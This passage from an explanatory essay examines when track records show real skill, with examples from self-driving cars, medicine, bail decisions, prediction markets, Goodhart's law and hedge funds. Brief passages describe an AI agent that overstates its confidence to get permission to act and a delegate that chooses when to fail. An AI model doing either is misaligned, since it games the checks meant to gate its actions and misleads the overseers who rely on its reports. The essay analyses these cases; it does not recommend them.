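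Conditions can also change after the record ends. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one place from tests in another. Waymo's comparison covers city streets, not motorways, in places with little snow, so the 271 million miles include almost no trials of driving in a blizzard. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

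The software also changed during those miles. Waymo combines the records of its releases because each would contain too few crashes on its own, and it tests each release separately before using it. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on safety, but it could hide a recent release that was worse. According to Waymo, its cars now drive more than four million miles a week. In two months with a new release, they would cover about 35 million miles, over which human drivers would have about seven serious crashes. If the release had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo would probably notice. But human drivers would cause only about 0.4 deaths over that distance, so Waymo could learn very little from deaths alone.

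The rule of three also assumes that failures happen by chance, so it doesn't apply to a fund manager who arranges to lose money rarely but heavily, or to a delegate that chooses when to fail.

### Records that are only lucky

A large enough group of unskilled stock pickers will include some with perfect records. If 10,000 of them flip coins to predict whether the market will rise or fall, about ten will be right ten times in a row.

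Even if some pickers have real skill, a perfect record is trustworthy only when such skill is common or very great. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 pickers can predict the market correctly 70% of the time. About three of them will get all ten calls right, along with almost ten of the 9,900 coin flippers. Someone who hires a picker with a perfect record therefore has a 77% chance of getting a coin flipper, and the picker's next call has only about a 55% chance of being right.

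A longer record helps, but how long it must be depends on the number of candidates. To keep the chance that any of 10,000 coin flippers has a perfect record below 5%, an investor would have to demand 18 correct calls in a row. Probably none of the skilled pickers would manage that either. It is more practical to pick out the dozen or so with perfect records and count only their later calls. Over the next 100 calls, the skilled ones should get about 70 right and the coin flippers about 50.

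Clean safety records have the same weakness. If 100 AI systems each fail on 0.3% of decisions, about five will get through 1,000 decisions without a failure. A buyer who sees only those five could easily think their developers did better work than the rest.

### Learning from whoever has the best record so far

Luck can do more harm when experts learn from one another. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. The true rate was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. At each of 100 steps, every scientist tossed the coin once and updated their beliefs. Some made larger random errors in updating than others, so some really were better at the task.

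The scientists also predicted each toss, and each had a public track record based on a version of the Brier score. Each scientist combined their own evidence with the average opinion of those with the best records so far. Some consulted only the top 5% of the community and others as many as the top half, and they also differed in how much weight they gave these opinions. For comparison, Huang ran a version in which the scientists ranked one another in the same way but relied only on their own tosses.

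Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who learned from the best performers had less accurate beliefs than those who worked alone. Recognition was also a poorer guide to expertise. Huang measured it by how central a scientist was in the network of who consulted whom, and it correlated much more weakly with accuracy when scientists learned from one another.

Both results began when some scientists had good records by chance after a few tosses and others adopted their mistaken opinions. As the scientists' beliefs became more alike, so did their predictions, and later tosses could no longer show clearly who was better. Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A scientist who says 70% and another who says 72% will have almost the same score. It would take about 8,400 tosses for the gap between their average scores to reach twice its standard error, and the simulation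 had 100.

Waiting longer to learn from others avoided much of this problem. In another version, the scientists ignored one another's opinions until the 51st toss, by which time the records had become informative. Their accuracy improved greatly once they began to learn from the best performers. At first, recognition was as closely related to accuracy as it had been when everyone worked alone, but the link weakened again as opinions converged. Huang also had half the scientists choose at random whom to consult. That stopped a few lucky people from dominating, but accuracy improved less because some scientists listened to poor performers.

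Neither remedy is easy to apply. Experiments can be too expensive for people to wait for 50 results, and each scientist has a reason to consult the apparent best even if the community would benefit from more variety. Huang suggests that something similar may have happened in psychology, where striking early findings shaped later research before other researchers failed to reproduce them. Her simulation can't show how much of the trouble this explains.

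Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman got a more encouraging result in 2022. In their model, people also combine their own observations with the opinions of others, but they learn the truth after each round. Anyone whose estimate was accurate becomes slightly more likely to consult the same people next time. Eventually the most reliable people mostly observe for themselves, and the less reliable ones listen to them.

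Huang gives three reasons for the difference. The people in Bruner and Holman's model change their habits slowly, so they consult one another almost at random for a long time before anyone becomes influential. They also learn only how well their own choices of adviser worked, whereas her scientists see everyone's record at once and rush to the same few leaders. Finally, the people in Bruner and Holman's model can change how many others they consult, while each of her scientists always consults the same share of the community. She thinks real science probably lies somewhere between the two models.

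In both models, therefore, people can find the real experts through past success, provided they don't all start copying the leaders too soon. Experts can still learn from each other without spoiling their records if each writes down a forecast before hearing anyone else's, and only that forecast is scored. Metaculus does something similar when it hides the professional forecasters' answers from the bots.

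## What if we never see what the other choice would have brought?

In Huang's simulation, every scientist learned how every toss came out. A doctor who gives a patient a drug sees what happens next, but can't see how the same patient would have done without it. This is a *counterfactual outcome*, what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Because nobody can observe it, a delegate can correctly predict every outcome we observe and still make bad choices.

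A hospital might have 100 patients and enough of a drug for 50. Half the patients are mild cases, and 95% of them survive with or without the drug. The other half are severe cases, and 40% of them survive without it and 60% with it. One adviser would give the drug to the mild cases, and another would give it to the severe ones. Both know these survival rates, so each correctly forecasts how patients will fare under their own plan.

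| | Treats the mild cases | Treats the severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors out of 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Survival among treated patients | 95% | 60% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Skill | 34% | 18% |

The first adviser saves ten fewer people, but the hospital could not tell this from any of the usual scores. The advisers' Brier scores are identical, and the first adviser even shows almost twice as much skill, because leaving the severe cases untreated makes it easier to predict who will live.

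The drug affects who survives, but some decisions don't affect the outcome that people forecast. For those decisions, the record shows what the other choice would have brought. If the grain cooperative sells in the autumn, its members can still look up the spring price, and a farmer who covers her hay can still see whether it rained.

The hospital also can't rely on a rule such as "help those at greatest risk", although that rule works in the example. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed trials in which New York community colleges sent randomly chosen students reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues found that a college able to remind only half its students would do very poorly if it chose those least likely to file on their own. Their preferred rule put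 students with middling chances of filing first and those with the lowest chances last. It achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, whereas picking half at random would achieve 50%.

### Outcomes seen only for those selected

Decisions can also determine which outcomes are recorded. Suppose 1,000 people with no savings apply to a bank for loans. Loan officers interview them and lend to the 200 who seem most dependable, of whom 180 repay. A model trained on the bank's files, which don't record the officers' impressions, will predict that 90% of borrowers with no savings repay. If only half of the 800 rejected applicants would have repaid, the repayment rate for all 1,000 would have been 58%. The model's forecasts will look accurate while the loan officers keep screening applicants, but they will be much too high if the bank dismisses the officers and lends to everyone the model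 approves.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Bail is the standard example, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on released defendants estimates the risk of reoffending for people a judge already considered safe enough to release, rather than for all defendants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar problems in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and credit.

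The missing outcomes also hide one kind of mistake more than the other. A bank finds out about every borrower who defaults, but not about the people it turned away who would have repaid, so it can keep rejecting good applicants for years while its record appears to improve. Similarly, a drug dog's handler never hears about the cars the dog wrongly ignored.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

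Even when everyone can see the outcome, the forecast may have helped cause it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this necessarily invalidated any widely trusted economic forecast. Suppose a bridge has a 30-minute delay when nobody forecasts one, and each minute of forecast delay diverts enough drivers to cut the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes then produces a delay of 15 minutes and looks badly wrong.

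But a forecast of 20 minutes produces a delay of 20. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a general version of this answer to Morgenstern, in which some forecast will match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. Forecasters may reach that forecast by using each observed delay as their next forecast. If they forecast 30 minutes, they see a delay of 15. They then forecast 15, see 22.5, and get closer to 20 with each update. If drivers reacted four times as strongly, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which such repeated updating settles down.

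*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Suppose a sound bank has a 2% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm, but is certain to fail if a trusted forecaster says it will. Forecasts of 2% and 100% are both perfectly calibrated. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.02 for the first and 0 for the second, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would do slightly better by predicting the failure and thereby causing it.

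### When an accurate medical model does harm

A model can do this kind of damage without anyone intending it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most from it.

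In an invented example, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without it. If the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more in every 100 of them die, and the gap in survival between the groups doubles from 20 percentage points to 40. A common measure of a model's performance, the *AUC*, is the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the groups are equally large, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so anyone monitoring it would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

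A hospital could just as easily make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that helps patients. If doctors give effective drugs to people whom the model rates at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the model will look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means for a simple case with two groups of patients, in which a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now treats only one group.

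| New policy | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients expected to do badly | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients expected to do badly | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients expected to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has made no difference to the outcomes it predicts. If 50% of a group survived before and 50% survive afterwards, the hospital either treats them as it always did or has changed a treatment that has no effect on them. In the radiotherapy example, the model would keep predicting 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours while only 30% survived,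 which would at least show that something had changed. But if engineers then made the routine repair of retraining the model on the new data, it would predict 30% and be perfectly calibrated again, which would remove the warning and leave the harmful policy in place.

### Trials, old decisions and lenient judges

The most dependable remedy is random assignment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some doctors at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. The MASAI trial made a similar comparison for breast screening, though it randomised the women rather than the doctors. If the hospital with the scarce drug tested its two advisers this way, it would need about 310 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in survival, and more if patients of the same doctor tended to have similar results. The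 hospital would still learn only the average difference, not which patients would have lived under the other plan.

Random assignment can also get around missing outcomes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to go free. The judge saw the score in a random selection of cases. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or didn't demand it from someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Nobody can observe the first kind of mistake, but the researchers could still estimate how the score changed the error rate, because random assignment made the share of people who would behave well without cash about the same in both groups.

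| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, then missed court | 150 | 140 |
| Released without cash bail, then came to court | 600 | 600 |
| Faced cash bail but would have come anyway | H − 600 | H − 600 |
| Total mistakes | H − 450 | H − 460 |

H is the unknown number in each group who would have come to court without cash bail. Random assignment makes H about the same in both groups, so the score prevents ten mistakes whatever H is. In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and found no significant improvement. The judge agreed with the recommendations somewhat more often after seeing them, but made mistakes at the same rate.

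The researchers could only calculate a range for how the score would have done without a judge, because it never decided a case alone. In the cases where the judge didn't see the score, its recommendation differed from the judge's decision 284 times. In 195 of these, the score recommended cash bail and the judge didn't require it, so the researchers could see how the person behaved. Only the other 89 outcomes were missing. Even allowing for those, following the score alone would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crimes. A language model also did worse than the judge, though it dated from 2024 or earlier.

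When nobody can run a new trial, old decisions may serve instead. *Inverse-propensity weighting* estimates the result of a new policy from past cases in which someone happened to do what that policy recommends. Each of these cases counts for more if the choice was rare:

estimated result = average over all past cases of [match × y / p]

Here y is the outcome, p is the probability that the earlier decision-maker would make the choice they did in such a case, and match is 1 if the new policy would have made the same choice and 0 if not. Suppose the hospital's old records cover 500 mild and 500 severe cases, and its doctors treated 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, chosen at random. The plan to treat only severe cases matches 100 untreated mild patients, of whom 95 survived, and 100 treated severe patients, of whom 60 survived. Each of these patients had a 20% chance of being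 handled as the plan would have handled them, so each counts five times. The estimate is (95 × 5 + 60 × 5)/1,000 = 77.5%, which is correct even though the hospital never followed the plan. Athey and colleagues used a refined version of this method to judge targeting rules that no college had tried.

The method fails if the doctors never gave severe patients the drug, because p is then zero and there is nothing to reweight. It is also unreliable when p is small. If the doctors had given the drug to only 1% of the severe patients, five patients would stand in for 500, and one more death among them would lower the estimate by ten percentage points. A delegate who always makes the same choice in the same circumstances therefore leaves a record that is almost useless for judging alternatives.

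The analyst also has to know p, or at least everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If the doctors gave the drug to the severe patients who looked strongest, the estimate will be too high. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that judges may likewise act on information missing from the data. Researchers may then have to report a range again.

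Sometimes we can learn what the other choice would have brought from a natural experiment. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to fill in missing outcomes. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom six miss court, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. The 20 extra people released account for the six extra missed dates, so about 30% of the defendants whom only the lenient judge would release miss court.

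This calculation assumes that the judges affect court attendance only by deciding whom to release, and that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. We can't use it to learn anything about the 20 people both judges keep in jail. Some researchers fill that gap by assuming that a person every expert rejects would have turned out badly. That may often be true, but the assumption relies on the experts' judgment, which their record was supposed to test.

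### Betting on policies

Robin Hanson proposed a more ambitious remedy in 1999, which he later called *futarchy*. Voters decide what they want, and the government uses betting markets to choose how to get it. Traders bet on what a measure of success, such as national income, would be under each policy. The government adopts the policy with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel the bets on the others and return the money.

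A market used to choose between policies has to cancel the bets on the rejected ones, because only the chosen policy produces a result to score. This gives traders a reason to lie, even under a proper scoring rule, which normally rewards honest forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market puts the chances at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that the true chance for solar is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar bets, and she scores nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. So she corrects the solar forecast to 1/3 but also claims that wind is hopeless. The company then chooses solar, the worse investment, and she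 expects to gain 2/9 of a point for her correction.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts from an expert if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues found a way to restore honesty in a market. The decision-maker must give every action some chance of being chosen, then divide the chosen action's score by the chance it had. If solar had a 10% chance, the company would multiply any solar score by ten. The trader's expected score for her solar forecast would then be 0.1 × 10 = 1 times the ordinary score, and she would gain nothing by changing the company's mind. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect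 any of them.

To get honest answers, the company must sometimes make the investment it thinks is worse. It can do this rarely, but if the chance is one in 10,000, it must multiply some payments by 10,000.

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can avoid the lottery by asking one expert for a recommendation and paying according to how things turn out, though this doesn't produce honest forecasts for the other options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that competition between two or more experts can also work if they gain only at one another's expense. But nobody sees what the rejected action would have done, so a mistake about it that all the experts share may never be discovered.

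Rewarding accuracy also isn't enough if the forecaster has its own stake in the decision. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that may act only if it reports enough confidence. If it is 70% sure and must report 80% to act, exaggerating worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01. It will overstate its confidence whenever the reward for acting outweighs that penalty.

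In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, Dynomight, argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem goes beyond traders' incentives to lie. A market that cancels its bets unless Tesla fires Elon Musk estimates the share price in situations where the board fires him. But the board might fire him because the company is already in trouble, so the price could be low even if firing him would help. Similarly, people with high vitamin D levels live longer partly because they are richer and thinner.

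Dynomight also gave an example in which the market makes the decision. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's heads. The organisers will toss whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 for heads. Traders should pay more for B if they expect someone to discover the truth about it before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and they will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. A user of the betting site Manifold set up this market, with the truth about B to be revealed a day before trading closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of B soon rose to 90%.

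Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he had known about this bias since 1999. He says it arises when new information comes out after traders set prices but before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and announcing the decision time just before it arrives. If nobody knows when the time will be right, each market can include "wait" as an option. Prices can also depend on decisions made at random, which removes the bias for the same reason that randomization works in a trial.

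The Manifold market is stronger evidence that such prices shouldn't be read as probabilities than that they shouldn't be used to make decisions. The truth about B came out before the market closed, so tossing the coin with the higher final price would produce heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 83.6% of the time, far more often than always tossing A. But a minister who looked at the prices a week earlier would have badly overrated B. Hanson's remedies seem workable for a company or city that makes many similar decisions and controls when it makes them, but there is little practical evidence yet. Manifold users later used futarchy to beat an opponent 4–3 at rock paper scissors, but random play would have won about half of such matches.

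### Wars and constitutions

A president who is considering a no-fly zone over a country at war can't declare it in a random half of cases. There have been few earlier no-fly zones, and historians can only partly reconstruct why governments declared them, so we don't know the probabilities we would need for reweighting. Other countries' choices offer a rough natural experiment at best. Traders in a market would have an incentive to bet honestly only if the president were willing to let a lottery decide, even if that started a confrontation. Dynomight adds that traders would take the declaration as a sign that the president was in an aggressive mood, and so would expect other dangerous decisions too. If the bet is on nuclear war, they may also doubt that they would survive to collect their winnings.

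After the decision, people can usefully compare the adviser's forecasts with what happened under the option the president chose. If she promised that enemy aircraft would stay away and that the neighbours would offer their airfields, anyone can check those claims within weeks. Repeated failures would be a good reason to stop listening to her. But if 5,000 people die, her supporters can say that 20,000 would have died otherwise, her opponents can say that nobody would have, and the record fits both claims. Constitutional changes may also take decades to show their effects.

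Her advice on smaller choices can provide evidence that she understands what causes what, which forecasts alone don't show. A foreign ministry might have enough observers for only 30 of 60 border districts. If it follows her choice of districts in some randomly chosen regions and its usual practice in others, it can measure whether her choices prevent more violence. Good results would be a reason to take her seriously on how armed groups respond to outsiders. They would be weaker evidence for trusting her on a no-fly zone, because a rival air force can retaliate in ways that a local militia can't.

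Constitutional reformers can sometimes test something close to the real decision. A country considering a new way to elect its parliament could first try it in 20 randomly chosen cities. An adviser who correctly predicts the effects on turnout and the number of parties has earned some trust on those points. The trial won't show whether a national government elected this way would hold together in a war or a banking crisis, because city councils don't have to deal with either. On that question, voters still need reasons from her that they can judge.

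## What happens to a record once rewards depend on it?

Choosing the 20 trial cities at random also keeps the reformers' adviser from picking places where she is sure to be right, which she would have good reason to do if her next contract depended on her record. People can learn much less from a record when it decides who gets hired than when nobody is competing over it.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a simpler form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

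- **Regressional:** choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest ones.
- **Extremal:** extreme scores come from conditions in which the usual link between score and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- **Causal:** someone changes the score without changing what it measures. If a teacher raises everyone's marks, nobody has learned any more.
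- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

Regressional errors occur even if everyone is honest. Suppose advisers' scores are the sum of skill and luck, which vary equally and both follow a bell curve. An adviser's expected skill, measured from the average, is then

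score × variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

or half the score. Someone who scores three units above average has an expected skill of 1.5. The best of 1,000 such advisers will typically score about 4.6, with a skill of about 2.3. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' theorem supplies the correction. The top scorer is still the best choice, but clients should expect less than the record seems to promise.

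That simple correction fails if luck is occasionally enormous. Suppose one adviser in 1,000 also gets ten extra units by luck. An adviser who scores five almost certainly didn't get them and has an expected skill of 2.5, but one who scores ten almost certainly did and is probably about average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that selecting for ever higher scores becomes useless or even harmful if the measure makes very large errors often enough.

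### Surgeons who choose their patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. In several studies, researchers found that deaths after bypass surgery then fell in New York, and they credited these "report cards" with improving care.

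But a surgeon can also lower his death rate by turning away the sickest patients. He might see 80 patients who each have a 2% chance of dying after surgery, and 20 sicker ones who each have a 10% chance of dying with surgery and a 20% chance without it. If he operates on everyone, he can expect 3.6 deaths, a published rate of 3.6%. If he refuses the sicker patients, his published rate will fall to 2%, but expected deaths among the 100 will rise to 5.6.

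In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for such choices in the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They judged how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the year before treatment. They also examined heart-attack patients, because hospitals have little say in who arrives with an emergency like a heart attack.

| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
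|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The average severity of illness among heart-attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients became healthier on average in the two states with report cards. After allowing for other differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards lowered the severity of illness among bypass patients by 3.7–5.3%. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

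The report cards also made sicker patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have treated them better. But surgeons performed more bypasses on healthier heart-attack patients and no more on sicker ones. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Only two states had them, so other changes there at the same time could explain part of the result.

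New York and Pennsylvania had already tried *risk adjustment*, which compares a surgeon's deaths with the number expected among patients like his. But analysts can adjust only for what the data contain. If two patients are both recorded as having diabetes and the surgeon can see that one has a much worse case, he still gains by refusing that patient. More detailed files would help, but they cost more, and the hospitals that fill them in have a reason to make their patients sound sicker. Chance is also a problem, because a surgeon with few cases can fall to the bottom of the list after two or three unlucky deaths, and he may lose more from a bad year than he gains from a good one.

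Another remedy is to include in the record the patients surgeons turn away. Pennsylvania later published results for heart-attack patients, which a hospital can't improve simply by refusing to operate, but people can learn much less about any one surgeon from such figures.

### Exaggerated forecasts

Forecasters may also have reasons to say something other than what they believe. Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* checked 169,163 rain forecasts that the American broadcaster made for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

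Bickel and Kim suggest that the channel overstated the chance of rain because of how it produced its forecasts, though it may also have wanted to spare viewers unexpected rain. Its forecasters didn't enter probabilities. They changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the numbers to fit. The program seems to have treated all chances below about 30% as "dry" and hardly distinguished between them. Forecasts for eight days ahead, which people rarely edited, overstated the chance of rain by about five percentage points on average, as much as same-day forecasts did. The overstatement is therefore weak evidence that rewards distorted the forecasts.

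Contests with a single prize give forecasters a clear motive to exaggerate. Suppose 100 people forecast ten independent events, and all correctly believe that each event has a 90% chance of happening. If everyone says 90%, they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one of them says 100% every time, he wins outright whenever all ten events happen, a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, exaggerating worsens his expected score, from 0.09 to 0.10, but only the forecaster with the best actual score gets the prize. Once the others notice, they will exaggerate too, and the organisers will end up hiring someone who exaggerated and got lucky.

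Organisers can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by paying everyone according to their score, though each person then receives only a small share of the money. They can also keep the single prize and raffle it. With 100 entrants, each starts with a 1% chance of winning, which rises or falls in proportion to the gap between their Brier score and the average of the others'. Entrants then have the best chance of winning if they forecast honestly, because that gives them the best expected score. But even a perfect forecaster never has more than a 2% chance.

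An expert may report honestly even when a judge prefers bold forecasts. Horner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a judge who must choose between a real expert and a quack without knowing which is which. In one equilibrium, the judge favours the more extreme speaker and the expert still tells the truth, while the quack imitates the expert and sometimes panders to what the judge already believes. Comparing experts with one another can, however, distort what they report. In Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, two experts with equal reputations can both be honest, but one who starts ahead may misreport what she knows to make the two harder to compare and keep her lead.

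### Fund managers who sell insurance

A fund manager can build an excellent record with no skill. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, imagine a manager named Oz who raises $100 million from investors. He picks an event that has a 10% chance of happening within the year and sells options that each pay $1 million if it does. In effect, he is selling insurance. At a fair price of $100,000 each, he can sell 111 options and still cover every claim, because the investors' $100 million and the buyers' $11 million add up to $111 million.

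Oz puts all the money in Treasury bills that pay 4%. If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return roughly 11 percentage points higher than that of the bills alone. If it does happen, the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Before Oz's fees, they do about as well on average as they would with Treasury bills. The chance that he gets through five years without a disaster is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At the usual rates of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of returns above the benchmark, he can expect more than $19 million in fees over that time.

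The trick works for any target. To beat a benchmark by a factor of x in one year, a manager sells insurance against an event with probability 1 − 1/x. He turns each $1 into $x with probability 1/x and loses it otherwise, so the average result is still $1. Foster and Young calculate how likely he is to keep a record with no losses.

| Extra return claimed each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
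|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Investors therefore have good reason to suspect luck or trickery behind a modest lead, even after 20 years. Daily reports instead of yearly ones don't help, because the manager can split the same risk into 365 smaller ones and have the same chance of surviving the year.

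Real funds do something similar. In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) found that selling insurance against stock market falls could match the risks and pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indices. A manager may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because he sincerely believes that the market overestimates the danger. If he is wrong, his investors will lose just as much as if he had deceived them.

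Investors might hope to deter people like Oz by changing how they pay managers. Foster and Young consider three ways to do this. Each can be illustrated with a manager who fakes an extra 3% a year for ten years.

A faker could still profit if investors held back all pay until the end of the ten years. Suppose the benchmark doubles in that time and the manager's fee is 20% of any gain above the benchmark's. On a $100 million fund, the faker has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million, and he pays nothing if the fund collapses.

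Requiring an unskilled manager to put his own money in the fund does little more. He can still expect to end up with 74% of the wealth a skilled manager would have, and he may be able to cancel his share of the risk by buying the same insurance privately.

A penalty for losses can't deter fakers without also deterring skilled managers, if the fakers care only about their average gain. Suppose every manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could have invested that money herself and made an extra $3.4 million over the ten years, so she will take the job only if the fee is larger than that. At a fee of $3.4 million, a faker has a 74% chance of gaining $3.4 million and a 26% chance of losing $10 million, so he breaks even at the same fee as she does. A more cautious faker might stay away.

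*Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) states the general result that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Anyone who reads a list of Oz's positions will see that he has sold $111 million of insurance. Investors who can't tell him from a skilled manager by results therefore need something close to reasons they can assess. But disclosure lets rivals copy a good strategy, and a clever manager can still hide his risks with complicated derivatives.

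In *Hedge Fund Wizards*, Foster and Young (2007) also want every fund to register when it opens and report its returns regularly. That wouldn't reveal Oz's method, but he would find it harder to close a ruined fund and start again under a new name.

### Choosing which record to build

Advisers often have some of Oz's freedom, because they decide which questions to answer in public. *Regulating Strategic Track-Record Building* (Fan 2026) studies this choice with three mathematical models. The models support Goldman's view that track records help novices judge experts. But an expert can steer a novice's decision by choosing which record to build, even if the novice has full information about that record, and only institutional rules can prevent this.

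A client can know exactly how an adviser's record was produced and still be steered by it. Suppose 30% of new advisers are good, nobody yet knows which, and a client will hire anyone who is more likely than not to be good. If an adviser answers hard questions that only good advisers get right, he has a 30% chance of being hired. If he chooses easier questions, which all the good advisers and 40% of the others get right, his chance rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. An adviser who passes the easier test is good with probability 0.3/0.58, or 52%, so the client is right to hire him even though she knows how easy the questions were. But 48% of the advisers hired this way are poor, compared with none of those who pass the harder test.

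The client can't solve this by thinking harder, because a record on easy questions doesn't contain the information she needs. If she alone refuses to hire based on an easy record, she only passes up a slightly favourable bet. If every client refused, advisers would switch to harder questions. A professional body could also force the switch by setting the questions itself.

Letting experts choose their questions can also make good experts look bad. Huang mentions a top scientist who is interested only in extremely difficult problems and so has a worse record than less able colleagues. Requiring everyone to answer the same questions makes comparisons fairer, whether experts would have chosen easy questions or hard ones. But compulsory answers take time, and an expert on barley may look foolish when she has to forecast the price of copper. Whoever sets the questions also gains some of the power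 advisers had when they chose their own, and could use it to favour a friend.

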